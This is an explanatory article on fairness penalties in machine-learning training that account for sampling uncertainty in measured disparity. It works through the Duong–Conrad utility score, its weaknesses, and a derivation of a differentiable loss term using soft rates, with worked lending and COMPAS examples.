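# Fairness penalties that account for uncertainty: training machine-learning models against unfairness that is only partly known

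## What is a fairness penalty, and why is measured unfairness uncertain?

A fairness penalty is a term in a model's training loss that grows as the model treats groups of people more unequally, so that training aims to reduce this inequality as well as prediction errors. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to predict who will repay a loan, do a job well, fall ill or reoffend. A model that learns from past records can favour one race or sex even when nobody intended it, and deleting race or sex from the inputs rarely helps, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

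The measured inequality is an estimate from data, often on very few people, and may be badly off. Most penalties treat the estimate as exact. In 2024, Duong and Conrad proposed a score that ranks decision-makers by both their measured disparity and its uncertainty. They said the score could be used in a loss function but did not try it.

### The penalised objective

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on past cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is log loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. The loss for each case is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose a lender's model puts a borrower's chance of repaying at 90%. If the borrower repays, the loss is 0.11, and if the borrower defaults, it is 2.30. The training loss is the average over all past borrowers.

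Gradient descent is the standard way to bring that average down. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. At each step the computer works out how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly (this list of slopes is the gradient), then moves every parameter a small distance downhill, and repeats the whole thing thousands of times. Any quantity with a usable slope can join the loss, so unfairness can too:

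minimise over θ:  L(θ) + λ · U(θ)

Here L is the prediction loss, U is a measure of unfairness, and the penalty weight λ sets how much unfairness counts relative to prediction error. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general objective in this form and describes the absolute gap between two groups' average predictions as the most common choice of U.

The value of λ determines how much accuracy training gives up to reduce the gap. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.53 and a gap of 0.05. At λ = 0.1, their totals (loss plus λ times the gap) are 0.520 and 0.535, so training selects the more accurate model. At λ = 1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.58, so it selects the more equal one. The choice switches at λ = 0.2, where λ times the 0.15 difference in gap equals the 0.03 difference in loss.

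*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) also gives a constrained version of this objective, which minimises L subject to U ≤ r, where r is the most unfairness the analyst will tolerate. In well-behaved problems each r corresponds to some λ, so the choice between the two versions is largely one of convenience. The penalty is easier to optimise with gradient descent, but analysts can explain a tolerance to a regulator more easily.

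### What counts as unequal

U needs a definition of equal treatment, and the common ones all compare a conditional rate across groups. The groups come from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex. For a lender and two groups A and B:

- Statistical parity asks that P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Both groups get loans at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity asks that P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). Among people who truly qualify, both groups get loans at the same rate.
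- Predictive parity asks that P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B). An approval is an equally good sign of repayment in both groups.

The absolute difference between the two sides is the disparity, written δ. When repayment rates differ between the groups, no lender that approves any creditworthy applicants can satisfy all three criteria at once. The choice of criterion also determines how many people the estimate uses. If ten people from group B apply, five of them would repay, and the lender approves four, then statistical parity uses all ten, equal opportunity uses only the five who would repay, and predictive parity uses only the four who were approved.

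A penalty is one of several ways to reduce a model's unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) sorts these methods by the stage at which they act. A lender can change the data before training, for instance by reweighting past loans so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. It can change the training objective, as a penalty does. Or it can leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the decisions, typically with a separate cut-off score for each group.

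A penalty requires control of the training process, which a lender that buys its scores from a vendor does not have. Separate cut-offs work on any finished model, but the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, whereas a penalty needs group labels only during training. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), a paper on fairness penalties for decision-tree models, says that adjusting a frozen model takes little effort but is generally inferior to adapting the model itself. That is usually true, but if the model's scores are already close to the best possible, well-chosen cut-offs do almost as well. Panero and colleagues add a reason that relates more directly to uncertainty: an analyst who treats the model as a black box and only adjusts its outputs cannot tell how much those outputs depend on chance in how the model was fitted.

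### The same disparity from 110 people and from 11,000

Consider two lenders with identical approval rates, judged by statistical parity.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Disparity | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lender | 60 of 100 | 4 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Large lender | 6,000 of 10,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.016 |

An ordinary penalty is the same for both lenders, λ × 0.20. Approving two more people from group B would have eliminated the small lender's disparity but changed the large lender's by only 0.002.

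The figure of 0.20 exactly describes what happened to these 110 people. It is uncertain as an estimate of how the lender's model treats people in general, including next year's applicants, because the 110 are a sample and the figure would vary from one sample to another. This variation is called sampling error. The standard error in the table measures its typical size and is calculated as √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B), where p is a group's approval rate and n is its number of applicants. For the small lender, ten-elevenths of the variance under the root comes from group B's ten people, so collecting more data on group A would barely reduce the standard error.

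A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about −0.12 to 0.52 for the small lender, which ranges from a moderate advantage for group B to a very large one for group A. For the large lender, the interval is about 0.17 to 0.23. If both groups had a true approval rate of 58%, the small lender would still see a gap of 0.20 or more in about one sample in four, while the large lender would almost never see one.

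*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys which found that analysts who ignore this error mistake random fluctuation for bias in small groups and overlook small but real disparities in large ones.

### Why the absolute gap comes out too large

If sampling error pushed the measured disparity up as often as down, it would at least cancel over many audits. It does not cancel.

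If two groups of ten applicants, A and B, each have a true approval rate of 50%, the true disparity is zero. In samples, the signed gap (A's rate minus B's) is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages zero. But the disparity is the absolute value of that gap, so a gap of −0.2 counts as 0.2 and no longer offsets a positive one. The two groups' rates match exactly in only 18% of samples, the disparity is 0.20 or more in half of them, and the average disparity is about 0.18. With a thousand people in each group, the average would be about 0.018, because a hundredfold increase in group size cuts the error tenfold.

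The general principle is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The absolute value is convex. So if D is the signed gap in a sample and d is the true gap,

E|D| ≥ |E D| = |d|

where E denotes the average over all possible samples. The inequality is strict whenever D can land on either side of zero. The excess is largest when the true gap is small: at the small lender's sample sizes, equal true rates of 58% produce an average disparity of about 0.13, whereas a true disparity of 0.20 produces about 0.22. All this concerns a model that somebody fixed before drawing the sample. A model that trains on the sample can adapt to it, which is a different problem.

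In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) used Jensen's inequality to prove that several measures of disparity across many groups are biased upward. One of these measures is the groups' average distance from their mean, which for two groups is half the absolute gap. In their simulations of 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures they tested overstated the true differences.

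They worried that someone would see an inflated disparity, retrain the model with a fairness constraint, and needlessly make it worse for every group. A fairness penalty carries the same risk. As a realistic example, they used the Adult data, a standard benchmark of US census records from 1994, to train a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then compared its true positive rates (the share of actual high earners it recognised) across racial and age groups. The usual intervals for the differences between groups excluded zero, which ruled out equal performance, but the intervals included zero after they corrected for the bias.

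Squaring the gap does not avoid this problem. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a squared penalty in one of its experiments, on the difference between groups' average raw scores. On average, the square of a measured gap equals the true squared gap plus the sampling variance, so with two groups of ten and a true rate of 50% in both, the penalty averages 0.05 when it should be zero. That experiment also computes the penalty within each batch, the small set of records used for one step of gradient descent. A batch of 64 from the large lender's 11,000 applicants would include about six people from group B, so the penalty can be poorly measured even when the dataset is large.

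Real data can be more extreme than the examples above. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the COMPAS recidivism data, which pair the risk scores that a commercial tool gave to criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with records of new arrests within two years. Researchers routinely use these data to test fairness methods, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year file, which raised the recidivism rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%.

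Narla set aside 1,235 of these defendants for testing, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One of the models had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest value possible. (Equalized odds extends equal opportunity by comparing the groups' false positive rates as well as their true positive rates.) Without those eight people, the gap was 0.296. A group with one member can only have a rate of 0 or 1, so when a measure compares the best-treated group with the worst-treated one, that group will tend to be one of the two.

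### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

Sampling error in a disparity is easy to confuse with other kinds of doubt, and the word "uncertainty" often has different meanings across papers on uncertainty and fairness.

A person's outcome is uncertain. Of ten loan applicants with identical records, seven may repay and three default, and a model that sees only those records cannot tell which applicants will repay. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Data on more people of the same kind will not reduce it, though more informative records might.

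The fitted model is itself uncertain. Had the lender trained it on a different sample of past loans, it might have given the same applicant a 70% chance of repaying rather than 55%. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data generally reduces it.

The measured disparity is also uncertain, as in the small lender's case. Even when the model is fixed and every decision is on file, ten people from group B are too few to show how the model treats the group as a whole.

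In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) studied uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the outcome. They trained Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each parameter instead of a single value, so repeated draws of the parameters give several predictions for the same person. They measured uncertainty about the model by how much these predictions disagreed, and uncertainty about the outcome by how far the individual predictions were from a firm yes or no.

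On one artificial dataset, a model was 95% accurate for both groups, and the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates was 1.07, well within the usual tolerance of 0.8 to 1.2. The model was fair by these standard measures, but its outcome uncertainty was 4.68 times as high for one group as for the other. On a second dataset, the positive prediction rates matched exactly, but uncertainty about the model was 2.75 times as high for one group. On a third, uncertainty was nearly equal, but accuracy was 74% for one group and 93% for the other. Neither equal predictions nor equal certainty therefore guarantees the other.

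Each artificial dataset had only 320 points, a fifth of them used for testing, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A model can also be less certain about the larger group. On the COMPAS data, the model was less certain about black defendants than about white ones on both counts, by factors of 1.55 and 1.46, although the data contain more black defendants (3,175 against 2,103).

None of these ratios gives a margin of error for a disparity. A lender could be equally certain about the applicants in both groups and still have only ten people from group B to estimate the disparity from. Panero and colleagues argue that the risk of deploying an unfair model depends on uncertainty in the fairness measure itself, rather than in the individual predictions. The two uncertainties are connected, because a different training sample would have produced a different model with a different disparity.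 A full estimate of the uncertainty in δ must include that variation as well as the chance variation in who applied.

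## How can one score combine unfairness with doubt about it?

Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, start with two companies whose applicants are all equally qualified and differ only in whether they belong to a yellow or a blue group. Company A hires every yellow applicant and rejects every blue one. Company B does the same but has far fewer applicants. Both companies have a disparity of 100%, but B's result could easily be chance, so Duong and Conrad judge A to be more discriminatory.

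If both companies hire everyone instead, the disparity is zero at both and the judgment reverses. Company A has treated the groups alike over many applicants, while B has had little chance to do otherwise, so A is now the better of the two. A small sample therefore counts in favour of a company that looks unfair and against one that looks fair. From best to worst, the order is:

1. certainly fair (disparity 0, uncertainty 0)
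2. uncertainly fair (disparity 0, uncertainty 1)
3. uncertainly unfair (disparity 1, uncertainty 1)
4. certainly unfair (disparity 1, uncertainty 0)

Duong and Conrad combine unfairness and uncertainty about it into one score, a utility, which they can compute for any decision-maker, human or machine. The usual way to compare candidates on two measures is to discard any candidate that another one beats on both. That method doesn't work here because more uncertainty is not always better or always worse.

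### From counts to a measure of doubt

Suppose a group has n applicants and the lender approves k of them. The group's true approval rate, p, is unknown, and Bayesian statistics describes what is known about it with a probability distribution. Duong and Conrad begin with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before any data arrive. This prior is Beta(1, 1), a member of the Beta(α, β) family of distributions, where α and β work like tallies of approvals and rejections.

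To update on the data, one adds the observed counts to the tallies. The posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and its variance is

V = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

At the small lender, group B (4 of 10 approved) has the posterior Beta(5, 7), with a variance of 0.0187. Group A (60 of 100) has Beta(61, 41), with a variance of 0.0023.

These numbers are hard to read, so Duong and Conrad rescale them. Once a group has at least one applicant, its variance is largest when it has exactly one, which gives Beta(1, 2) or Beta(2, 1) and a variance of 1/18. They divide each group's variance by 1/18, then average the two groups to get the normalised uncertainty:

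s = (18V_A + 18V_B) / 2

The value of s is 1 when each group has one person and approaches 0 as both groups grow. For the small lender, the normalised variances are 0.042 and 0.337, so s is 0.189. For the large lender, s is 0.002.

The value of s depends on how many applicants the lender approves as well as how many there are. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, use Beta posteriors to predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. They write the variance as μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3), where μ is the mean of the posterior, so for a given n the variance is largest when μ is one half. A group of ten has a normalised variance of 0.35 if the lender approves five of them and 0.11 if it approves none.

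For the same reason, more data can increase the variance. If a lender has approved all nine applicants from a group, the group's normalised variance is 0.12, and rejecting a tenth applicant raises it to 0.19. Duong and Conrad are therefore wrong to state that the variance always falls as either tally grows, although 1/18 is still the correct maximum. They also call uncertainty from small samples aleatoric. Ergun and colleagues call the variance of the posterior epistemic, which is the better label because more data reduce it on average.

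The uniform prior has little influence except in tiny groups. It is equivalent to adding two imaginary applicants, one approved and one rejected, so in a group of n applicants its weight in the estimated rate is 2/(n + 2). That is a sixth for a group of ten and 2% for a group of a hundred. Ergun and colleagues tried replacing the uniform prior with one estimated from related data. On 79 pairs of AI systems and benchmarks, the average squared error was almost the same (0.2003 with the estimated prior and 0.1996 with the uniform one). These results are only a loose guide to loan approvals, but they give no reason to think the uniform prior is a serious weakness.

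### Distance from the best and worst cases

Each decision-maker is now a point in a square, with disparity δ on the horizontal axis and uncertainty s on the vertical one. The ideal point is (0, 0), certainly fair, and the worst is (1, 0), certainly unfair. The Duong–Conrad utility is the distance to the worst point minus the distance to the ideal one:

u(δ, s) = √((1 − δ)² + s²) − √(δ² + s²)

Duong and Conrad adapted this from TOPSIS, a 1981 method for choosing among options that differ on several criteria. Scores range from −1 to 1. The four cases listed above score 1, 0.414, −0.414 and −1, so they are in the required order.

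| | Disparity δ | Uncertainty s | Utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lender | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.547 |
| Large lender | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.600 |

A little algebra makes the formula easier to interpret. Multiplying and dividing by the sum of the two distances gives

u(δ, s) = (1 − 2δ) / (√((1 − δ)² + s²) + √(δ² + s²))

The numerator contains only the disparity. The denominator is 1 when there is no uncertainty and grows with s, to at most 2.41, so uncertainty moves the score towards zero. It lowers the score when the disparity is below 0.5, where the score is positive, and raises it when the disparity is above 0.5, where the score is negative. At a disparity of 0.5, the score is zero whatever the uncertainty. Duong and Conrad call the points with this disparity an indifference curve, because all the decision-makers on it get the same score.

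When s is 0, the utility is 1 − 2δ, so one can convert any score into the disparity that would produce it with no uncertainty. The small lender's score of 0.547 is equivalent to a known disparity of 0.227, so its uncertainty lowers its score as much as an extra 2.7 percentage points of disparity would. For a company that has had one applicant from each group, the equivalent known disparity is 0.29 if it hired both and 0.71 if it hired only one.

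The small lender scores worse than the large one even though the evidence against it is much weaker. This conflicts with the usual argument for the utility. In his doctoral dissertation, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Machine Learning*, Duong (2024) argues that discrimination against a smaller group should count less because statistical conclusions about small samples are less reliable. Duong and Conrad write that the score can protect decision-makers from accusations when their disparity is uncertain. Both statements hold only for disparities above 0.5. Auditors usually worry about far smaller disparities, where uncertainty makes the score worse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* gives 0.2 as an example of the threshold at which they report a problem.

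Duong and Conrad themselves seem uneasy about the 0.5 line. They call a disparity of 50% "quite high in practice" and, between two decision-makers with disparities that large, advise choosing the one whose disparity is more uncertain. Their formula gives both the same score. To match their advice, it would need to switch from penalising uncertainty to excusing it at some disparity below 0.5.

### The published experiments

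Duong and Conrad first calculate uncertainty and utility for the two companies. Recruiter A hires all three yellow applicants and none of the three blue ones, so its uncertainty is 0.480 and its utility is −0.629. Recruiter B has one applicant from each group and hires only the yellow one, so its uncertainty is 1 and its utility is −0.414. B ranks higher, as Duong and Conrad intended.

They then generated every possible result for two groups of 1, 5, 10 or 50 people, which gave 4,900 decision-makers. The lowest score, −0.994, went to those that accepted all 50 people in one group and none of the 50 in the other. Those that accepted all 100 people and those that rejected all 100 tied for the highest score, 0.994, because variance is smallest at extreme rates. Those that accepted 49 of 50 in both groups or 1 of 50 in both had the next highest score, 0.988. This exercise confirms that the formula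 orders cases as its definition implies, but not that the order is a good one, since there was no independent judgment to compare it with.

The only real data were the COMPAS records. Duong and Conrad trained four standard classifiers on 80% of 7,214 records to predict rearrest, and tested them on the rest. They kept all the racial categories and defined disparity as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of favourable predictions (no rearrest). For all four classifiers, those two groups were the six Asian and the four Native American defendants in the test set.

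| Classifier | Favourable, Asian | Favourable, Native American | δ | s | u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0 | 72.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.833 | 0.366 | −0.508 | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 | 0.288 | −0.753 | 71.1% |
| Random forest | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 | 0.288 | −0.753 | 70.2% |

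Ten people out of more than 1,400 determined these scores. If logistic regression had made a favourable prediction for one more Native American defendant, its utility would have risen from 0 to 0.38. Choosing the most extreme pair of groups also tends to select very small ones, as in Narla's test on the same data, but the formula for s treats the pair as if the analyst had chosen it in advance.

Ranking by utility gives the same order as ranking by disparity alone, as Duong and Conrad acknowledge. They argue that the utility is still essential for separating decision-makers with equal disparities, but the only such pair here, the support vector machine and the random forest, also has equal uncertainty, so the two remain tied. They suggest using accuracy to break the tie. Logistic regression, their overall choice, was also the most accurate of the four, so an analyst who considered only accuracy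 would have picked it too.

More fundamentally, this experiment is a weak test of the uncertainty term because all four classifiers made predictions for the same ten people. The amount of evidence is therefore the same for each, and the differences in s come entirely from the rates of favourable predictions. The situation that motivated the score, in which one company has many applicants and another has few, never arises when an analyst compares models on a single test set.

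### Which parts of the score are arbitrary

Duong and Conrad say that anyone rational who shares their ordering of the four cases will prefer the decision-maker with the higher utility. This does not follow, because the ordering covers only the four corners of the square. Consider another function:

v(δ, s) = −δ + 0.5 · s · (δ − 0.1)

At the corners, v gives 0, −0.05, −0.55 and −1, so it puts the four cases in the required order, and its score always falls as disparity increases. But under v, uncertainty starts to raise the score once disparity passes 0.1, whereas under u this happens only above 0.5. The small lender scores −0.191 under v and the large one −0.200, which reverses their ranking. The choice of function therefore determines whether uncertainty raises or lowers the score at disparities of ordinary size. Duong and Conrad recognise that other functions could replace theirs, and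 they advise users to check that the resulting rankings match their preferences.

The score also depends on how the two distances are combined. Standard TOPSIS divides the distance to the worst point by the sum of the two distances, whereas u subtracts one distance from the other. The ratio also puts the four cases in the required order, but it penalises the small lender's uncertainty about twice as heavily as subtraction does, equivalent to adding five percentage points of disparity. A lender whose disparity is known to be 0.24 would therefore rank as worse than the small lender by subtraction but better by the ratio.

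Another choice is how to measure uncertainty. Averaging the two variances does little harm, even though the doubt that matters concerns the difference between two rates. If the groups' posteriors are independent, the variance of that difference is V_A + V_B, and s is exactly nine times that, so ranking by either gives the same order.

A variance is a squared quantity, unlike a disparity, so s shrinks much faster than the standard deviation. Between the small lender and the large one, the standard deviation of the difference falls by a factor of 9, from 0.145 to 0.016, but s falls by a factor of 80. As a result, the utility barely responds to uncertainty even when a lot of it remains. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.06 to 0.34, yet s is only 0.042, and it lowers the utility by only as much as an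 extra 0.16 percentage points of disparity would. Replacing s with its square root would put both measures on the same scale. The small lender would then score 0.43 and the large one 0.60.

Duong and Conrad use the raw rates throughout, but they also consider calculating a Bayesian disparity from the means of the posteriors. The two versions differ most when samples are small, though Duong and Conrad say the difference there is only marginal. Recruiter B's raw disparity is 1. Its posterior means are 2/3 and 1/3, so its Bayesian disparity is 1/3, while recruiter A's is 0.6. The Bayesian disparity alone therefore ranks B as fairer than A. But it is zero for any company that hires everyone from equal numbers of yellow and blue applicants, so it cannot distinguish such a company with few applicants from one with many.

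A single score also leaves out information in the full posterior. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* applies Bayesian methods to the signed difference. The method draws many pairs of approval rates from the posterior, subtracts one rate from the other in each pair, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes zero, the analyst reports a violation. For the small lender, the posteriors described above give a probability of about 89% that group A's true approval rate is higher, which is suggestive but too low for the range to exclude zero.

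This approach also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, if a decision-maker rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to establish a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The utility, by contrast, gives a precise score even to two groups of one person each. But a test gives only a yes or no at a chosen level of confidence, so it cannot rank two lenders that both pass, which is what Duong and Conrad set out to do.

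### The remark about the loss function

Duong and Conrad designed the utility for choosing among finished decision-makers. Their procedure scores every candidate on a list and picks the one with the highest score. In their conclusion, they add that the utility "can also be incorporated into the loss function of a machine learning model", so that training would penalise decisions that are certainly unfair.

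They did not train any model this way and scored the four COMPAS classifiers only after training. Duong's dissertation does not return to the idea in its proposals for future work, which cover better optimisation algorithms for editing datasets, further metrics and data, and regression tasks. The remark also does not address how to use gradient descent when u depends on counts of yes-or-no decisions, which change in jumps and so provide no slope to follow.

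## How is such a score turned into something a model can be trained on?

A lender's model usually gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off, say 50%. If a training step raises one applicant's probability from 43% to 44%, the number of approvals doesn't change, and neither does the Duong–Conrad utility. The utility's gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the model.

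The usual way around this is to use each group's average predicted probability, called its soft rate, instead of counting decisions. If one applicant in ten moves from 43% to 44%, the group's soft rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point, so even a tiny change in the model's parameters changes the rate.

### Building the loss term

The construction below is a derivation from the formula that Duong and Conrad published, with no training experiments behind it.

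Let π_i be the model's predicted probability for person i, and n_g the number of people in group g. The group's soft rate and soft count are

q_g = (sum of π_i over group g) / n_g  and  k_g = n_g · q_g

The disparity becomes δ = |q_A − q_B|. For the uncertainty, the soft count takes the place of the number of approvals in the posterior, which is now Beta(1 + k_g, 1 + n_g − k_g). Its variance is

V_g = (1 + k_g)(1 + n_g − k_g) / ((n_g + 2)²(n_g + 3))

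and s = 9(V_A + V_B), as with ordinary counts. The formula works for fractional counts too. A soft count of 4.3 is the number of approvals one would expect if the lender approved each applicant by lottery, using the model's probabilities as the odds.

Training minimises a loss, whereas higher utility is better, so the sign has to change. Duong and Conrad also give a version of their utility that runs from 0 to 1, namely (u + 1)/2. One minus that is (1 − u)/2, which is 0 for a certainly fair decision-maker and 1 for a certainly unfair one. The full objective is

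minimise over θ:  L(θ) + λ · (1 − u(δ, s)) / 2

When s is 0, the utility is 1 − 2δ and the added term is λδ, the ordinary disparity penalty. The new penalty therefore differs from the ordinary one only to the extent that there is uncertainty, and λ has the same scale in both.

Gradient descent needs to know how u responds to each of its two inputs. The partial derivatives are

∂u/∂δ = −(1 − δ)/√((1 − δ)² + s²) − δ/√(δ² + s²)

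∂u/∂s = s/√((1 − δ)² + s²) − s/√(δ² + s²)

For the two lenders from the running example, suppose that the soft rates equal the actual approval rates, 60% and 40%.

| | Penalty | ∂u/∂δ | ∂u/∂s | Slope of the penalty in δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lender (110 people) | 0.227λ | −1.70 | −0.46 | 0.85λ |
| Large lender (11,000 people) | 0.200λ | −2.00 | −0.01 | 1.00λ |

The small lender's penalty is higher, but it falls more slowly as the gap closes. Only the slope affects training, so at this disparity the small lender's model gets a push towards equality that is about 15% weaker than the large lender's.

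The chain rule carries these slopes back to the groups' soft rates. For group B it gives

slope of the penalty in q_B = −(λ/2) · [∂u/∂δ · ∂δ/∂q_B + ∂u/∂s · ∂s/∂q_B]

Group B has the lower rate, so raising q_B reduces the disparity δ by the same amount, and ∂δ/∂q_B = −1. The uncertainty s changes at the rate ∂s/∂q_B = 9n_B²(1 − 2q_B)/((n_B + 2)²(n_B + 3)), which is 0.096 for the small lender. The slope with respect to q_B is therefore −(λ/2)(1.70 − 0.04), or about −0.83λ, and nearly all of it comes from the change in disparity.

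Each applicant's probability has a weight of 1/n_g in the group's soft rate. If the model turns raw scores into probabilities with the standard S-shaped logistic curve, a probability π changes by π(1 − π) per unit of raw score, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. The penalty therefore acts mostly on applicants the model is unsure about.

The penalty also acts far more strongly on members of the small group. When λ = 1 and an applicant's predicted probability is 50%, the penalty's slope with respect to that applicant's raw score is 0.021 in the small lender's group B but only 0.0021 in group A. The slope of the average log loss is 0.0045. For the ten people in group B, the fairness term therefore outweighs the prediction term by more than four to one, even though the two look comparable when summed over all 110 applicants.

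Software such as PyTorch applies the chain rule automatically, so a programmer only has to write the formula for the loss. The absolute value in δ makes the slope change sign abruptly at exact equality. Training with a fixed step size will jump back and forth across that point, and the standard remedy is to shrink the steps over time.

For equal opportunity, the soft rates and the group sizes n_g cover only people who repaid. Predictive parity is harder because it concerns the people the lender approves, and that set depends on the model. Its soft version is the sum of π_i over group members who repaid, divided by the sum of π_i over everyone in the group. The denominator is a soft number of approvals, so the amount of evidence changes as the model trains.

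### When soft rates mislead

Two groups can have equal soft rates and very different approval rates. Suppose the model gives all ten applicants in group B a 60% chance of repaying. In group A, it gives five applicants a 90% chance and five a 30% chance. Both soft rates are 60%, so the soft disparity is zero. But with a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves everyone in group B and half of group A, a disparity of 0.5.

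The uncertainty estimate can be just as inaccurate. If ten applicants all have a predicted probability of 45%, the soft count is 4.5, but the lender approves none of them. The group's normalised variance is 0.34 using the soft count and 0.11 using the real count.

A soft rate is a surrogate, a smooth quantity that training optimises in place of the measure one cares about. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that surrogates can fail badly. It examines several popular methods, some of which replace each yes-or-no decision with the model's raw score and limit the difference between the groups' average scores. Adding the same constant to everyone's score leaves that difference unchanged, but it moves people across the cut-off and can greatly change the true disparity. In one of the paper's artificial examples, a model satisfied the relaxed constraint but was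 still clearly unfair, and shifting its boundary changed the true fairness without changing the relaxed measure.

Flexible models make this worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on data from 1,000 people in the Adult census dataset, varying how flexible the model was and how strict the fairness limit was. For the most flexible models, tightening the limit had no effect on the true disparity. Such a model can satisfy the limit by giving extreme scores to a few people, which changes the average score a lot but barely changes the number of approvals.

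They also examined a method that combines an upper and a lower bound on the disparity and comes with a mathematical guarantee. On their example data, a model could satisfy the method's constraints only if the permitted disparity was above 1.13. Since no disparity can exceed 1, the guarantee was useless on that data.

Soft rates built from probabilities are less vulnerable than raw scores. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one person can change the soft rate by at most 1/n_g. Adding a constant to every raw score also generally does change the soft disparity. Soft rates are still far from safe, as the example with equal soft rates of 60% shows.

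*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) makes the surrogate resemble the decision more closely by replacing the yes-or-no decision with tanh(c · max(0, f)), where f is the raw score and c is a small constant. On a toy dataset, this followed the true disparity better than the relaxations that Lohaus and colleagues had criticised. However, the function is flat for every rejected applicant, so the penalty can change the model only through applicants it already approves. A steeper logistic curve has a similar drawback. As the curve gets closer to a sharp step, fewer applicants have scores where its slope is large enough to be useful.

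The surrogate can also measure the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. They required the average log loss to be nearly equal for white and non-white people, then measured the gap in positive predictions on new data.

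| Training method | Gap in positive predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.20 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on the accuracy difference | 0.18 | 21.1% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian (constraint) | 0.17 | 22.3% |
| Switching subgradient (constraint) | 0.21 | 21.2% |

Kliachkin and colleagues observed that the switching subgradient method, which alternates between reducing the loss and repairing the constraint, satisfied the constraint better than any other method, but its gap in positive predictions was no smaller than with no fairness term. They later attribute this to the method favouring accuracy over the constraint, which contradicts their observation. A model can be equally wrong about two groups while predicting high incomes much more often for one of them. In these data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people actually earned more than $50,000.

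With any surrogate, an easy safeguard is to apply the real cut-off to people held out from training, count the decisions, and calculate δ, s and u from those counts. Lohaus and colleagues build a similar check into their method, SearchFair. It varies the weight of a signed penalty from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other, and looks for the value in between at which neither group has an advantage in actual decisions.

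### Small training batches

So far, every training step has used all the applicants. That is easy with 110 people and feasible with 11,000, if each record is a short row of numbers. Large networks, especially those that process images, train on small batches, which makes the uncertainty term wrong.

Suppose a batch contains 60 people from group A and 4 from group B, and the model approves about half of each. Calculated from the batch, s is about 0.36, whether the lender has 110 applicants or a million, because it reflects the uncertainty from having only four people from group B in the batch. For the lender with a million applicants, the correct value is 0.002. At a disparity of 0.20, using 0.36 instead weakens the slope ∂u/∂δ from −2.00 to −1.40, so training pushes the model towards equality 30% less than the data justify.

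The value would also fluctuate from step to step. About three in ten random batches of 64 from the large lender's applicants would contain four or fewer people from group B. About one in 450 would contain none, so group B would have no soft rate in that batch.

A common remedy is to draw equal numbers from each group, as Kliachkin and colleagues did whenever they estimated their constraints. This makes the disparity less noisy but does not fix s. A batch with 32 people from each group gives an s of about 0.12 for both the small lender and the large one, even though the small lender has only ten people in group B and would have to repeat some of their records, which adds no new evidence.

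The group sizes in the formula for V_g should therefore come from the full dataset and stay fixed throughout training. The soft rates change as the model learns, but a running average can track them. After each batch, one might set each group's average to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the batch's soft rate. δ, s and the derivatives of u are then computed from these averages, and the current batch supplies only the last factor in the chain rule, the slope of each soft rate with respect to the parameters. For the large lender, an average over roughly the last hundred batches covers nearly 600 draws from group B instead of six. However, the average lags behind the current model, since some of those predictions came from an older version.

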